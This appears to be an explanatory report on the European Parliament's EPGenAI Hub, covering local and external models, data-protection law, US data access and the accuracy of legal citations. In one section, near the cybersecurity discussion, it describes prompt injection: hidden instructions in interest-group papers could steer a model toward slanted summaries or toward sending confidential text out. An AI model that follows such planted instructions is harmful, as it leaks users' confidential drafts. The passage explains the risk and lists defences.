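The larger GPT-OSS model thus fits on one data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one on a good desktop computer. Mistral Small 4 at 8 bits needs two such GPUs. These are minimums, because a model also stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation while it writes, separately for each user. Long documents and many simultaneous users therefore take up more memory. The sample command in vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* splits the model across two GPUs, but the page's default configuration uses eight larger ones.

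Both models save computing time with a design called mixture of experts. Mistral Small 4 has 128 groups of parameters, called experts, and routes each token to only four of them, plus one that it always uses. It therefore computes each token with about 6.5 billion of its 119 billion parameters. This makes it fast but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may go to different experts.

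Parliament has not revealed which model versions it runs or on what hardware, but running them locally need not be a huge project. A single server with eight 80 GB GPUs could hold several copies of both the larger GPT-OSS model and Mistral Small 4, although serving thousands of people at peak times might take more.

Running models locally is less likely to save Parliament money. Mistral charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens to run Mistral Small 4 on its own servers. If the 2,100 people who reportedly use AI in Parliament each sent 20 prompts a day, with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per prompt, the total bill would be about $25 a day. One data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands of euros, before electricity and engineers' salaries, so Parliament would be paying extra for confidentiality.

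### Parliament's data centre

The most obvious place to host the local models is the data centre that DG ITEC set up in 2023. This followed the Bureau's decision in February 2021 that Parliament's data centre had to meet the Tier IV standard. In paragraph 110 of the discharge resolution, MEPs call the data centre a "significant investment" that is key to hybrid work.

The Bureau made that decision almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it almost certainly wasn't planning for language models. GPUs for AI use far more power and give off far more heat than ordinary servers, and a data centre designed for email and videoconferences may be able to power and cool only a few racks of them. No source states that EPGenAI Hub's local models run there, but it seems likely, since there would be little reason to build such a facility and host them elsewhere.

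### Retrieval: adding documents to the prompt

A model can draw only on information from its training and the prompt. To check whether an amendment contradicts an existing regulation, a user has to get the regulation into the prompt, but a whole archive will not fit. Retrieval first finds the relevant passages, which are then added to the prompt.

The software splits the documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A small language model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software saves these in a database called a vector store. When a user asks a question, the software turns it into numbers too, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and pastes them into the prompt above the question. The model that writes the answer can then use those passages. An assistant who asks about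 "unsprayed strips" can therefore find an article on "buffer zones", which a search for the exact words would miss.

GPT@EC does this with documents that users attach to their prompts. A system can also run entirely on an institution's own machines. The European Space Agency runs its ASK ESA assistant with an open Mistral model and a vector store, both on its own premises, according to slides by ESA (2025).

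No source shows that EPGenAI Hub has retrieval, but Parliament uses it elsewhere. Euronews (2024) reported that Parliament's Archibot covers more than two million documents going back to 1952, so it must have some way of selecting from them. Parliament may also have a local retrieval system. The QA Company, a supplier, claims that Parliament adopted an on-premise version of its QAnswer product in 2024, and QAnswer's website advertises answers grounded in a customer's documents, with citations. Nothing links QAnswer to the new platform, but DG ITEC would have earlier work within Parliament to draw on if it wanted to add retrieval.

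Retrieval would also make the choice of model matter more. With an external model, the retrieved passages leave Parliament along with the question, and users may not see which passages the software picked. A harmless question could pull in a paragraph from a confidential note. The store would also have to enforce existing access rights. Otherwise, even with no outside company involved, an assistant working for one political group could get an answer based on another group's negotiating papers. Limiting a shared store to published laws and tabled amendments would avoid both problems and still cover much of what people need.

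### How much do users lose by staying local?

The Next Web describes the external models as more powerful, and there is little reason to doubt it. The strongest models of late 2026 are closed, so Parliament cannot download them. The two GPT-OSS models date from August 2025, which is old for this field, and Mistral Small 4 came out in March 2026. Even the external models may not be the best available, since Sonnet is Anthropic's middle line, below Opus.

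It is much harder to say how large the gap is for Parliament's users without knowing the model versions. Many of the published scores for the likely versions come from the models' developers. For example, the scores in SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss-120b* are OpenAI's own. The Decoder's *Mistral's new Small 4 model punches above its weight* reports that Mistral Small 4 equals or beats some of Mistral's earlier models in the company's internal tests, but this is little evidence of how it compares with Claude or ChatGPT.

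GPT-OSS and Mistral Small 4 can both be set to do more or less reasoning before they answer, and GPT-OSS's scores vary with that setting. If DG ITEC chose a lower setting to keep waiting times short, users would get weaker answers than expected from the published scores.

The gap probably matters very little for the 90-word amendment. Shortening a paragraph is easy for any of these models, and the assistant can compare the two versions in a minute. The gap should matter more when a task is long or has many steps, such as finding every place in a 200-page law that an amendment would affect. Smaller models also tend to be weaker in languages with less training text, which could disadvantage offices working in Maltese or Irish.

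Each model can also process only a limited amount of text at once. The larger GPT-OSS model can take in 131,072 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words of English and usually fewer in other languages. Mistral Small 4 can take in about twice as much. A file with thousands of amendments can exceed both limits, so the software would have to process it in batches.

Many of the most demanding tasks involve public documents. Secretary-General Chiocchetti said in November that AI could help staff sort through thousands of amendments, Stanciuc reports. Tabled amendments are public, so staff could use an external model for this. The difficult cases are texts that are both long and confidential, such as an unfinished compromise on a major law before negotiations with the Council. The assistant then has to use a weaker local model, do the work by hand or take a risk with an external model. Knowing how often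 this happens would be more useful than any benchmark score.

### Why offer models from several suppliers?

The main advantage of offering more than one model is that users can choose the one that suits their material. With a second supplier, Parliament can also switch if a company raises its prices, withdraws a model or has an outage. The local models would keep working even if Parliament lost its internet connection.

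Replacing a model is fairly simple technically. Many serving programs and suppliers accept prompts in a similar format, so the platform can often switch to a new model with small changes to its software. Parliament seems to want this flexibility, since it was already reviewing the line-up in July. The models becoming available through the Commission's new cloud contracts include open-source and European ones, but these would also count as external.

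Offering several models creates work for DG ITEC, which has to test each one, secure it and replace it when a better version appears. Every local model takes up GPU memory, whether or not anyone is using it. Mistral Small 4 at 8 bits and the larger GPT-OSS model together need about 184 GB before DG ITEC loads Llama. Each external supplier adds a contract to negotiate and retention terms to monitor.

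Having several models also makes the platform harder to use. A parliamentary assistant choosing among five models can't easily tell that using GPT-OSS keeps a draft inside Parliament while using ChatGPT sends it outside, particularly as both come from OpenAI. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. DG ITEC could hide most of this complexity by offering two buttons, one for confidential work and one for public documents, and choosing the model behind each itself. Users would lose some of the choice the July reports describe, but most people doing routine tasks such as shortening an amendment would probably not miss it.

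## Does the platform protect confidential drafts and personal data?

The platform can keep a confidential draft away from outside companies if the user picks a local model. With an external model, protection depends on Parliament's unpublished contract with the supplier and on when US law lets American authorities demand the supplier's data. Even a local model leaves some risks inside Parliament, such as a colleague reading the logs.

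Parliament has published little about how the platform handles personal data. No privacy notice or impact assessment for EPGenAI Hub had been found by early December 2026, although Parliament's public register of data processing may contain an entry. Until Parliament publishes more, the best guides are the data protection law for EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor's advice on applying it to AI, and a four-year case about the Commission's use of Microsoft 365.

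### Which documents could go to which model?

Parliament has not published a list of which material is sensitive enough to need a local model. A sensible division would look roughly like this:

| Kind of information | Example | Local model | External model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public texts | A Commission proposal | Yes | Yes |
| Unpublished drafts and negotiating positions | An unfinished compromise amendment | Yes | Best avoided |
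| Constituents' personal data | A letter about a refused pension | Yes, if the task requires it | Only under a suitable contract, and without sensitive details |
| Classified documents | A restricted paper on sanctions | No | No |

A leaked draft can do political damage. For example, if an unfinished compromise shows that a political group would accept a later deadline, its opponents can stop offering anything better. Data protection law does little to prevent this, because it covers only information about identifiable people, and a compromise on fishing quotas may not mention any. A contract with Anthropic could fully comply with that law and still leave a negotiating position exposed, so Parliament has to protect such drafts through its own confidentiality rules and the terms of its contracts.

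Constituents' letters are rarely of strategic interest but often full of personal data. The law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include health, religion and political opinions, and people who write to an MEP often reveal at least one of these. The European Ombudsman tells staff not to enter such data, or anything about criminal convictions, into GPT@EC, and to fill in a form when they find documents that contain it. If Parliament adopted the same rule, assistants could not use the platform for much of an MEP's mail, even with a local model. Deleting the sender's name would help, but a village name and a rare illness can be enough to identify someone.

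Classified documents should not go into the platform. The EU has four levels of classification, from Restricted to Top Secret, and institutions may handle these documents electronically only on systems approved for the relevant level. Nothing suggests that EPGenAI Hub has that approval. Running a model on Parliament's own servers would not be enough, because they would also have to be separate from the ordinary office network. The Commission also appears to exclude classified documents from its own tool, GPT@EC, which has a "Sensitive non-classified" setting.

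### Who is responsible for the data?

Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 is the data protection law for EU institutions. It closely resembles the GDPR, which covers companies and national authorities. It applies whenever an institution's software handles personal data, although it does not mention AI.

The law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Parliament is almost certainly the controller for the platform as a whole. If a user picks an external model, the company running it, whether OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company, acts as a processor, and Article 29 requires a contract that binds that company to follow Parliament's instructions.

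A local model may involve no outside processor, unless a contractor runs the machines. Parliament's downloading Llama does not make Meta a processor, since Meta never receives the prompts. The EDPS's guidelines, *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), include a similar example, in which one EU body builds a recruitment tool and sells it to another. The seller has no access to the buyer's data, so it is responsible only for its own work in developing the tool.

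The EDPS is the controller for its own use of GPT@EC. The Commission's IT department is a processor when it provides the tool to EDPS staff, but a separate controller for activities whose purposes it sets itself. Microsoft, Mistral and Amazon are also processors.

Each MEP's office decides why it keeps constituents' letters, so the MEP may be the controller of that data, possibly under the GDPR, with Parliament as the processor. In that case, a constituent who wants to know what happened to a letter would have to ask the MEP first. Under the guidelines, institutions should work out these roles case by case and record the result. Parliament ought to do this before it opens the platform to every office.

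### Purposes, impact assessments and transfers

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a controller may collect personal data only for specific purposes and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. An assistant who asks a model to shorten a reply to a constituent is still dealing with the constituent's request. If the office asked the model to sort all its correspondents by likely voting preference, it would be using their letters for a quite different purpose.

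The principle also protects the platform's users. Parliament will probably log prompts for security. Searching those logs to tell a committee chair which offices write their amendments with AI would be a new purpose, and Parliament would first have to show that it was compatible with the original one. The logs might still be used against staff, however. The EDPS, for example, reserves the right to ask the Commission for information about EDPS staff's use of GPT@EC for administrative enquiries and disciplinary proceedings.

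An impact assessment is a written analysis of how a use of personal data could harm people and what the institution will do about it. Article 39 requires one before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk, particularly if it involves new technology. A chatbot into which thousands of people can paste letters about illnesses or asylum claims very probably needs one. The institution must ask its data protection officer for advice, and must consult the EDPS if it can't reduce the risk by reasonable means.

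The European Ombudsman carried out an assessment for its GPT@EC pilot, which involved a single model and a much smaller staff than Parliament's. The law does not require institutions to publish these assessments, so Parliament may well have an unpublished one for EPGenAI Hub. But Parliament must keep a public register of its data processing and tell people how it uses their data. These duties apply as soon as testers enter real personal data, even if the platform has not launched.

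The Regulation also restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A transfer can occur even if the servers are in Europe, for example if an engineer in the United States opens the data remotely. The simplest legal route is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. Without one, the institution usually needs other safeguards, such as standard contract clauses.

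The EU's 2023 adequacy decision for the United States, called the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, covers only American companies that have joined it. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, challenged it at the EU's General Court, lost in September 2025 and appealed. ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026), a Russian article from July, reports that the court has allowed Microsoft to take part in support of the Commission. EU judges struck down two earlier such arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. If they struck down this one, Parliament would need another legal basis for any personal data that its external suppliers send to the United States.

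### What the EDPS asks of institutions

The EDPS announced its first guidelines on generative AI on 3 June 2024 (EDPS, 2024) and revised them on 28 October 2025. The main changes are a refined definition of generative AI, a compliance checklist, a clearer account of who is a controller or processor, and detailed advice on legal grounds, purposes and people's rights (EDPS, 2025). The clearer account of these roles is probably the most useful change for Parliament, because its platform combines downloaded models with models it buys as a service.

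The guidelines are not binding law, but the EDPS also enforces the Regulation, so an institution would take a considerable risk by ignoring them. Under the guidelines, an EU institution may build or buy AI tools if its internal rules allow it and it meets the legal requirements.

The checklist starts with defining the purpose and the legal ground for using personal data. Parliament's most likely ground is that the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest, the ground the EDPS and the Ombudsman both use for GPT@EC. EU institutions cannot rely on "legitimate interest", which AI companies may use when they train their models. Parliament would also have to record its processing, assess the risks, check its suppliers and be able to answer people who ask for access to their data.

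Encryption can make such requests harder to answer. If DG ITEC cannot read the logs, it cannot easily search them when a constituent asks whether anyone pasted their letter into the platform. Short retention periods are a better solution. In one of the guidelines' examples, an institution tells someone that it has kept nothing from their chatbot conversations for more than 30 days.

The most difficult requirement is that institutions verify that a model's developer did not use personal data unlawfully to build it. This applies both to Llama on Parliament's own servers and to Claude on external ones. Developers usually train these models on huge amounts of text from the web, which inevitably includes personal data, and many publish few details. Parliament could demand documents from a company that sells it a service, but if it has downloaded a free model, it may have no contract that entitles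 it to them. Local hosting keeps prompts on Parliament's servers, but it may make this check harder.

Another example in the guidelines is closer to what MEPs asked for in April 2026. An institution planning to transcribe its meetings carries out a security assessment and decides to run the speech recognition model on its own premises instead of the developer's online service. It also trains its IT staff and hires an outside auditor. The EDPS evidently considers local hosting a reasonable response to the risks, though it does not present it as the only lawful option.

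### The Microsoft 365 case

The closest precedent for Parliament's external models is the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 office software. The EDPS began investigating it in May 2021, after the EU's Court of Justice struck down the previous EU-US data arrangement in *Schrems II*. The case lasted until July 2025.

On 8 March 2024, the EDPS decided that the Commission had broken the Regulation in several ways (EDPS, *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law*, 2024). Much of the problem was the Commission's 2021 contract with Microsoft Ireland, which did not specify clearly enough what types of personal data Microsoft could collect or for which purposes. The Commission had therefore failed to ensure that Microsoft handled the data only on the Commission's instructions.

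The Commission had also not worked out which data would go to which recipients in which countries, so it could not tell what protection the data needed. It had agreed standard contract clauses with Microsoft's American parent company without the required authorisation from the EDPS.

Finally, the Commission had not done enough to prevent unauthorised disclosure. It had not assessed the laws of all the countries the data might go to. It also had not ensured that, for data processed in the EEA, only EU or national law could stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about a request for the data.

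The EDPS reprimanded the Commission and gave it until 9 December 2024 to comply. From that date, the Commission also had to suspend all data flows from Microsoft 365 to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries without an adequacy decision. By then the United States had an adequacy decision for participating companies, which limited the effect of the suspension. The EDPS did not order the Commission to stop using Microsoft 365, and said it had considered the need not to compromise the Commission's public tasks.

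Both the Commission and Microsoft went to the EU's General Court. The Commission's action, dated 17 May 2024, sought to annul the decision, according to heise online's *Microsoft 365*. Meanwhile, the Commission worked on complying with the decision. It sent the EDPS a report on 6 December 2024, three days before the deadline, and further changes to the contract on 3 July 2025.

Eight days later, the EDPS closed the case. Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, accepted that the Commission was "now in control of what happens" when it used the software. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who held the office of Supervisor, based this on several corrections:

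- The Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes, and had given Microsoft and its subcontractors binding instructions.
- The contract now named the countries and recipients to which data could go. Microsoft had also finished its EU Data Boundary, an arrangement for keeping customers' data in Europe, though with exceptions.
- Microsoft could disclose data processed in the EEA only if EU or national law required it. For data processed elsewhere, the foreign law had to offer essentially equivalent protection.

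Wiewiórowski still allowed exceptional transfers to certain countries without an adequacy decision, for important reasons of public interest, after the Commission had shown that such transfers had been small and occasional since December 2024. Some of the measures were still only "scheduled" when the case closed. The EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) announced the outcome on 28 July.

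The case shows that an EU institution can lawfully use an American cloud service, but only after much work on the contract. A chatbot should be no harder to cover in such a contract than email, because users can paste anything into either. The EDPS would therefore probably expect Parliament to be just as specific with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Parliament could use terms that the Commission has already negotiated with cloud companies. But Wiewiórowski's conclusions cover only the Commission's use of Microsoft 365, so Parliament cannot rely on them to show that its own use of Claude Sonnet is lawful, even if the prompts go through a cloud company with a similar contract.

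### When can US authorities demand data stored in Europe?

US authorities can demand data from an American company even if the data are on a server in Dublin or Frankfurt. Congress made this explicit in the CLOUD Act of 2018, after Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. Under the act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control". Investigators still need a legal order, usually a warrant from a judge if they want the content of messages. OpenAI, Anthropic and the large American cloud companies probably all count as providers.

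Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act separately lets US intelligence agencies require communications providers to help collect the messages of non-Americans outside the United States. A special court approves the general procedures but not each target. Congress grants this power for a few years at a time, and the 2024 extension ran until April 2026, so the exact terms may change.

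"Foreign intelligence" can include information about US foreign affairs, so a European negotiating position on tariffs or technology rules might qualify. Since 2022, a presidential order has barred US agencies from collecting information to give American companies a commercial advantage, but a president can change the order.

On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit authorisation. He added that this had never happened. PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* describes a "striking disconnect" between this testimony and the closure of the Microsoft 365 case a few weeks later.

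This criticism has some merit. The revised contract forbids Microsoft to disclose data processed in the EEA unless EU or national law requires it, but a contract cannot cancel a US court order. If Microsoft received an order for the Commission's data in Dublin, it would have to fight the order, break the contract or disobey the court. Still, Wiewiórowski found only that the Commission had taken the measures the Regulation requires. That is a lower standard than the guarantee the senators wanted, and his finding does not rule out such a conflict.

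### How far do contracts, encryption and European hosting help?

A contract helps most if it stops the supplier from keeping prompts, because a company can't hand over a draft amendment that it deleted as soon as the model had answered. GPT@EC has such terms with its cloud suppliers, and Parliament could insist on the same. Parliament could also require suppliers to challenge foreign orders and to report those orders when the law allows. These terms wouldn't stop an authority from ordering a company to intercept future prompts, but they would greatly reduce the amount of old material available.

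Encryption protects stored files better than it protects prompts to a language model. If Parliament encrypted a file and kept the only key, a cloud company could store the file but would have nothing readable to hand over. A prompt can't be protected this way because the supplier's computer has to decrypt it for the model to process it. Some cloud companies offer a partial solution called confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data from the machine's operators during processing. Parliament would still have to trust the hardware maker and the software, and there is no sign that the platform uses this technique.

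European hosting reduces transfers and limits how many engineers abroad can access the data. It does not rule out access under the CLOUD Act, which depends on who controls the data. It also may not prevent all transfers. Microsoft and Amazon process GPT@EC's data in European data centres, but according to the Ombudsman's record, international transfers might still occur with models on Microsoft's cloud.

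A European supplier with European servers, such as Mistral, would be less exposed to US law, but could still be subject to it if it did enough business in the United States. The local models offer much stronger protection. Although Llama and GPT-OSS are American, Meta and OpenAI do not hold the prompts, so a US authority would have to ask Parliament for them.

### Which risks remain with a local model?

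Someone can probably read even GPT@EC's encrypted logs, since an audit log that nobody could open would be of little use. According to the Ombudsman's record, the Commission logs "access to encryption keys", so presumably someone can use those keys in an investigation. For Parliament, it would matter a great deal whether that person needed a second person's approval, and whether the MEP concerned would find out.

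Outsiders can also request logs. The EDPS's notice lists courts, inspectors and members of the public as possible recipients of data from GPT@EC, with public requests made under the EU's law on access to documents. An MEP's unfinished draft would probably be safe from a public request, because Parliament's rules generally treat members' own papers as Parliament documents only once the members have tabled them. A prompt written by an official in the administration might not be protected. The simplest safeguard is to store less data. GPT@EC, for example, deletes the saved chats of anyone who has not logged in for more than six months.

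Access rights are a bigger risk if DG ITEC connects the platform to shared folders. Many organisations have old folders that too many people can open, and this usually goes unnoticed because nobody knows where to look. If a model searches those folders, users can much more easily find files they should not see, whether deliberately or by accident. The EDPS guidelines tell institutions to test whether such systems leak personal data from the documents they search. Parliament should also test for leaks of political secrets, which the guidelines do not cover.

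Attackers can also hide instructions in a document, a technique known as prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the attached document as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from reference material. A position paper could therefore contain a sentence that a human reader would overlook but the model might follow. MEPs' offices are an obvious target because they receive papers from interest groups every day.

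How much harm this could do depends on what the platform can do. If it can only write text on the user's screen, it would probably produce a slanted summary, which an assistant can catch by reading the paper. If it can also search internal files and contact outside websites, an instruction could make it collect confidential text and send it out, even though the model runs on Parliament's own servers. DG ITEC can reduce the risk by blocking outside connections and requiring users to confirm any action beyond writing an answer. The EDPS also recommends having specialists attack the system to find weaknesses, and training staff to recognise the risks.

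Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841, the cybersecurity law for EU institutions, makes much of this mandatory. Each institution had to set up a framework for managing cyber risks by April 2025, with its top management responsible. The framework must cover all the institution's unclassified systems, including its own servers and any cloud services it buys, so it applies to both kinds of model on the platform. The institution must also assess how mature its cybersecurity is at least every two years, take measures that match its risks and consider its suppliers' security.

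After a significant incident, Parliament must send an early warning within 24 hours to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' shared cybersecurity service, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Under Regulation 2018/1725, it must also notify the EDPS of a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An assistant who pastes a constituent's medical history into a personal ChatGPT account may well have caused such a breach, but Parliament can report it only if the assistant tells it what happened.

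## How reliable are these models for legislative work?

The models are fairly reliable for work that a person can check quickly, such as translating or shortening a text. They are much less reliable for legal research, where they sometimes make up references and a convincing mistake can take days to disprove. There is little evidence on how well they summarise EU laws or draft amendments.

No test of EPGenAI Hub itself had been found by early December 2026. The available studies mostly cover the model families the platform offers (GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral), but not necessarily the same versions, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The error rates in these studies are therefore only a rough guide to those a parliamentary assistant would see on the platform.

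### Summarising

The Commission already summarises documents with a language model. Slator, a news site about the language industry, reports that the Commission's translation department released the EU Institutional LLM in July 2026 and that the model powers a multilingual service called eSummary. The department adapted it from Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model from Mistral, using the EU institutions' database of professional translations. It scored higher than the original Mixtral on a benchmark of EU texts in every language the department tested. But Slator gives no error rate for the summaries, and the model is not among the five in Parliament's July test.

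A summary is far more likely to be right if the user attaches the text. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) checked 300 answers in which language models had stated what an American court decided from only the case's reference and year, and found that 42 were right. The answers came from an earlier study of older models, so today's models would probably do better. Still, a parliamentary assistant who asks for a summary of a directive by its number, without attaching the text, is making the same kind of request.

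A model is much less likely to invent things when the text is attached. Errors in its summary are more likely to be small, such as a missing exception or a "may" changed to "must". They are hard to notice without reading the original, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Asking the model to cite an article number for each point makes checking faster, but it doesn't reveal what the summary left out.

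### Translating

The best evidence on translation comes from Parliament's own translation department. Lorini, Vlaic and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with EuroLLM-22B, an open-weight model built for European languages. Each model translated about 87,000 short passages of EU legislation from English into the other 23 official languages. The researchers also fine-tuned, or further trained, some copies of EuroLLM on Parliament's past translations.

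They then compared the results with the official translations. One of their measures, the translation edit rate, counts the changes per 100 words needed to turn a translation into the official version. The original EuroLLM's translations needed 41 changes, Claude's needed 37, and those of the best fine-tuned EuroLLM needed 30. Many of these changes would not correct an error, because a good translation can use different words from the official one. On COMET, a score designed to predict human judgements of quality, the gap was much smaller, with 92.3 for the best fine-tuned model and 91.3 for Claude.

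Part of the fine-tuned model's lead probably comes from training on text similar to the test passages. The researchers drew all the legislative passages from the same 112 documents and split them at random into training and test sets. They filtered out near-duplicates, but the training set still contained other sentences from the same laws, with the same terminology. Claude received only a plain instruction to translate, with no glossary or examples. Using Parliament's established terms is an advantage in legal translation, but the lead might shrink on a new law about an unfamiliar subject.

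The study also relies entirely on automatic scores, so it does not measure how often a translation changed a legal duty. That error matters most when all 24 language versions of a law are equally binding. Lorini and colleagues propose an evaluation by specialised translators. They also left amendments out of the test, although translating them is one of the jobs Parliament might most want help with.

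Of the two, only Claude Sonnet was on the platform's July list. The adapted EuroLLM that Parliament has published probably comes from this work or closely related work. If DG ITEC added that model to the platform, assistants could translate a confidential compromise on Parliament's own servers, apparently without losing quality.

### Why do models invent laws?

References to EU laws follow a regular format, which a model learns from thousands of examples. But it has to learn separately which number belongs to which law. A good model nearly always gets the GDPR's number, 2016/679, right because it appears so often in training text. The number of an obscure regulation on feed additives may appear only a few times, so the model is more likely to produce a wrong number in the correct format.

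Nothing in this process checks whether the law exists. Once the model has written a false number, it uses that number along with the rest of the text to compute the next words. It may then add a suitable title, date and article, which make the invented law look more convincing.

Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT invents citations in legal drafting. They gave 92 prompts to eight generations of its default free model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The prompts asked for documents like those in which American courts had found invented cases. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in two legal databases.

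About a quarter of GPT-3.5's citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These are minimum figures, because the researchers counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or its name and reference belonged to different cases. They counted a real, correctly cited case as correct even if it didn't support the argument.

Even a low rate adds up in a long document. If a share *r* of citations is false and the errors are independent, the chance that a document with *n* citations contains at least one false one is:

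1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

For a paper with 20 citations, that gives 22% at GPT-4o's rate and 74% at GPT-5.1's rate. The newer models also include more citations in each document.

The experiment covers American case law, so the exact rates may not hold for EU legislation. GPT-5.1 is also no longer OpenAI's latest model. The experiment did not include any of the platform's local models, which would probably invent more references than the external ones when answering from memory, since smaller models generally retain fewer facts.

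### How much does retrieval help?

Retrieval puts relevant passages into the prompt, so the model can copy a regulation's real number. This should greatly reduce invented references, but the search may still miss the right law or return a version that is no longer in force. The model may also misstate a passage or fill in missing details from its training data.

Commercial legal research tools have these problems too. Magesh and colleagues tested retrieval-based products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) summarises their result as fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses. That wording is probably too strong, because Magesh and colleagues also counted answers that were wrong or cited a real source that didn't support them. The range is also a rate per response, so it can't be compared directly with the rates per citation for ChatGPT.

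*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) checked 221,000 web links and found that models had made up 3–13% of them, even with retrieval.

For Parliament, a citation that misstates a real law may be more dangerous than one to an invented law, because the error is harder to detect. Anyone can find out within a minute that a regulation doesn't exist by looking up its number in EUR-Lex, the EU's free database of its laws, but it takes a careful reader, and possibly a lawyer, to establish that Article 12 of a real regulation doesn't impose the duty described in a model's output.

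AI can help with the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from American legal briefs and combined them with the 300 answers about court decisions. GPT-5, equipped with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. But its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%, which implies that around six in ten of its warnings were false. It also missed nearly half of the wrong page references. An assistant could use such a checker to decide what to verify first, but someone would still have to check the text.

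People do not always do this, even when they have a professional duty to. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number kept growing even after judges began imposing penalties.

### Parliament's archive chatbot

Archibot, the public archive chatbot that Parliament built on Claude, has used retrieval to answer questions since 2024. Users can ask in any of the 24 official languages, even about documents that exist in only one, and the answers include references.

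*Future-proofing archives in the digital age* (Delépine, 2025) describes how Archibot selects the text for its answers. The software divides the documents into passages of about 300 tokens. For each question, it collects the 10 best results from a keyword search and the 20 best from a search by meaning, then ranks these 30 again and keeps no more than eight. Claude therefore seems to write each answer from at most about 2,400 tokens, or fewer than 2,000 English words, taken from a collection of more than two million documents. If the decisive passage is not among those eight, the answer will probably be incomplete or wrong.

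Anthropic advertises that the tool cuts the time needed to search and analyse documents by 80%, but doesn't explain how this was measured. Delépine, who works for Parliament, writes that retrieval grounds the answers in archival sources, "avoiding the hallucination problem".

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, disputed such claims on 3 April 2025. ICCL's *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025) draws on documents it requested from Parliament, which showed that Parliament had tested the tool with 30 questions, all in French. Parliament had tried Claude and Amazon's Titan model, and said it had also tried ChatGPT 3.5 but did not supply the results. When asked for the first president of the European Parliament, Claude answered "Robert Schuman 7". ICCL suspects this is a Brussels café's address that Claude had memorised.

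ICCL also criticised Parliament's preparation. Parliament had not carried out a risk assessment or a data protection impact assessment, and its documents described the expected users as researchers, archivists and historians, although the tool was open to everyone. Parliament had no contract with Anthropic because it used Claude through the Commission's contract with Amazon.

The Schuman example is weaker than it looks, because only the "7" is clearly wrong. ICCL introduces it as a mistake about the first president of the Commission, but the answer it quotes is about Parliament. The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic Claude is Confused About European Parliament History, But Who Isn’t?* points out that Schuman is a defensible answer. He became president in 1958, when the assembly took a new name, while Paul-Henri Spaak had led its predecessor from 1952.

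The blogger asked Claude the same question twice and got Spaak the first time and Schuman the second. Claude was answering without the archive, so this is weak evidence about Archibot. Archibot should be more consistent because Parliament has set its "temperature" to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable token each time. But if the most probable answer is wrong, the model will tend to repeat it.

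ICCL's better argument is that the test was too small. ICCL doesn't report how many of the 30 answers were right, but even a perfect result would have proved little. A chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong still has about a 4% chance of answering all 30 questions correctly (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The test also didn't cover the other 23 languages.

No reply to ICCL from Parliament or Anthropic had been found by early December 2026. Delépine presented his account at an archivists' meeting in June 2025, two months after the criticism, which the published article doesn't mention. In August 2026 the website of the Archives of the European Parliament still invited visitors to "chat directly with the Archive's documents".

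The tool has a disclaimer that users can show or hide, and an instruction to ask about the years 1952 to 1994 or debates from 1999 to 2004, according to Finn and Khosrowi's *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*. They doubt that disclaimers are enough, since people who ask about an unfamiliar subject may not recognise a wrong answer. Parliament has also suggested questions such as "What was the Maastricht Treaty?", which encourage people to treat the chatbot as a general history book.

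Parliament's tests compared Claude Sonnet 3.0 and 3.5. Both models are now old, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the Claude Sonnet model on EPGenAI Hub. No newer accuracy test of Archibot seems to be public.

### Drafting amendments and the cost of checking

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures the quality of AI-written amendments. The ChatGPT experiment is the closest substitute because it also involved drafting.

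An amendment can be flawed even if all its references are real, because it also has to fit the rest of the law. Suppose a pesticide law defines the term "professional users" and places its duties on them. A parliamentary assistant asks a model to add a rule about unsprayed strips along rivers. If the model writes "farmers" instead of "professional users", the sentence reads well but may exempt the contractors who do much of the spraying. Attaching the whole law to the prompt makes this mistake less likely, but the assistant still has to check the wording against the definitions.

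Correcting an AI tool's legal error can take a lot of staff time. Secretary-General Chiocchetti gave an example of wrong legal advice from an AI tool that Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove. Neither Stanciuc nor Kitson explains what the legal question was or how many lawyers worked on it.

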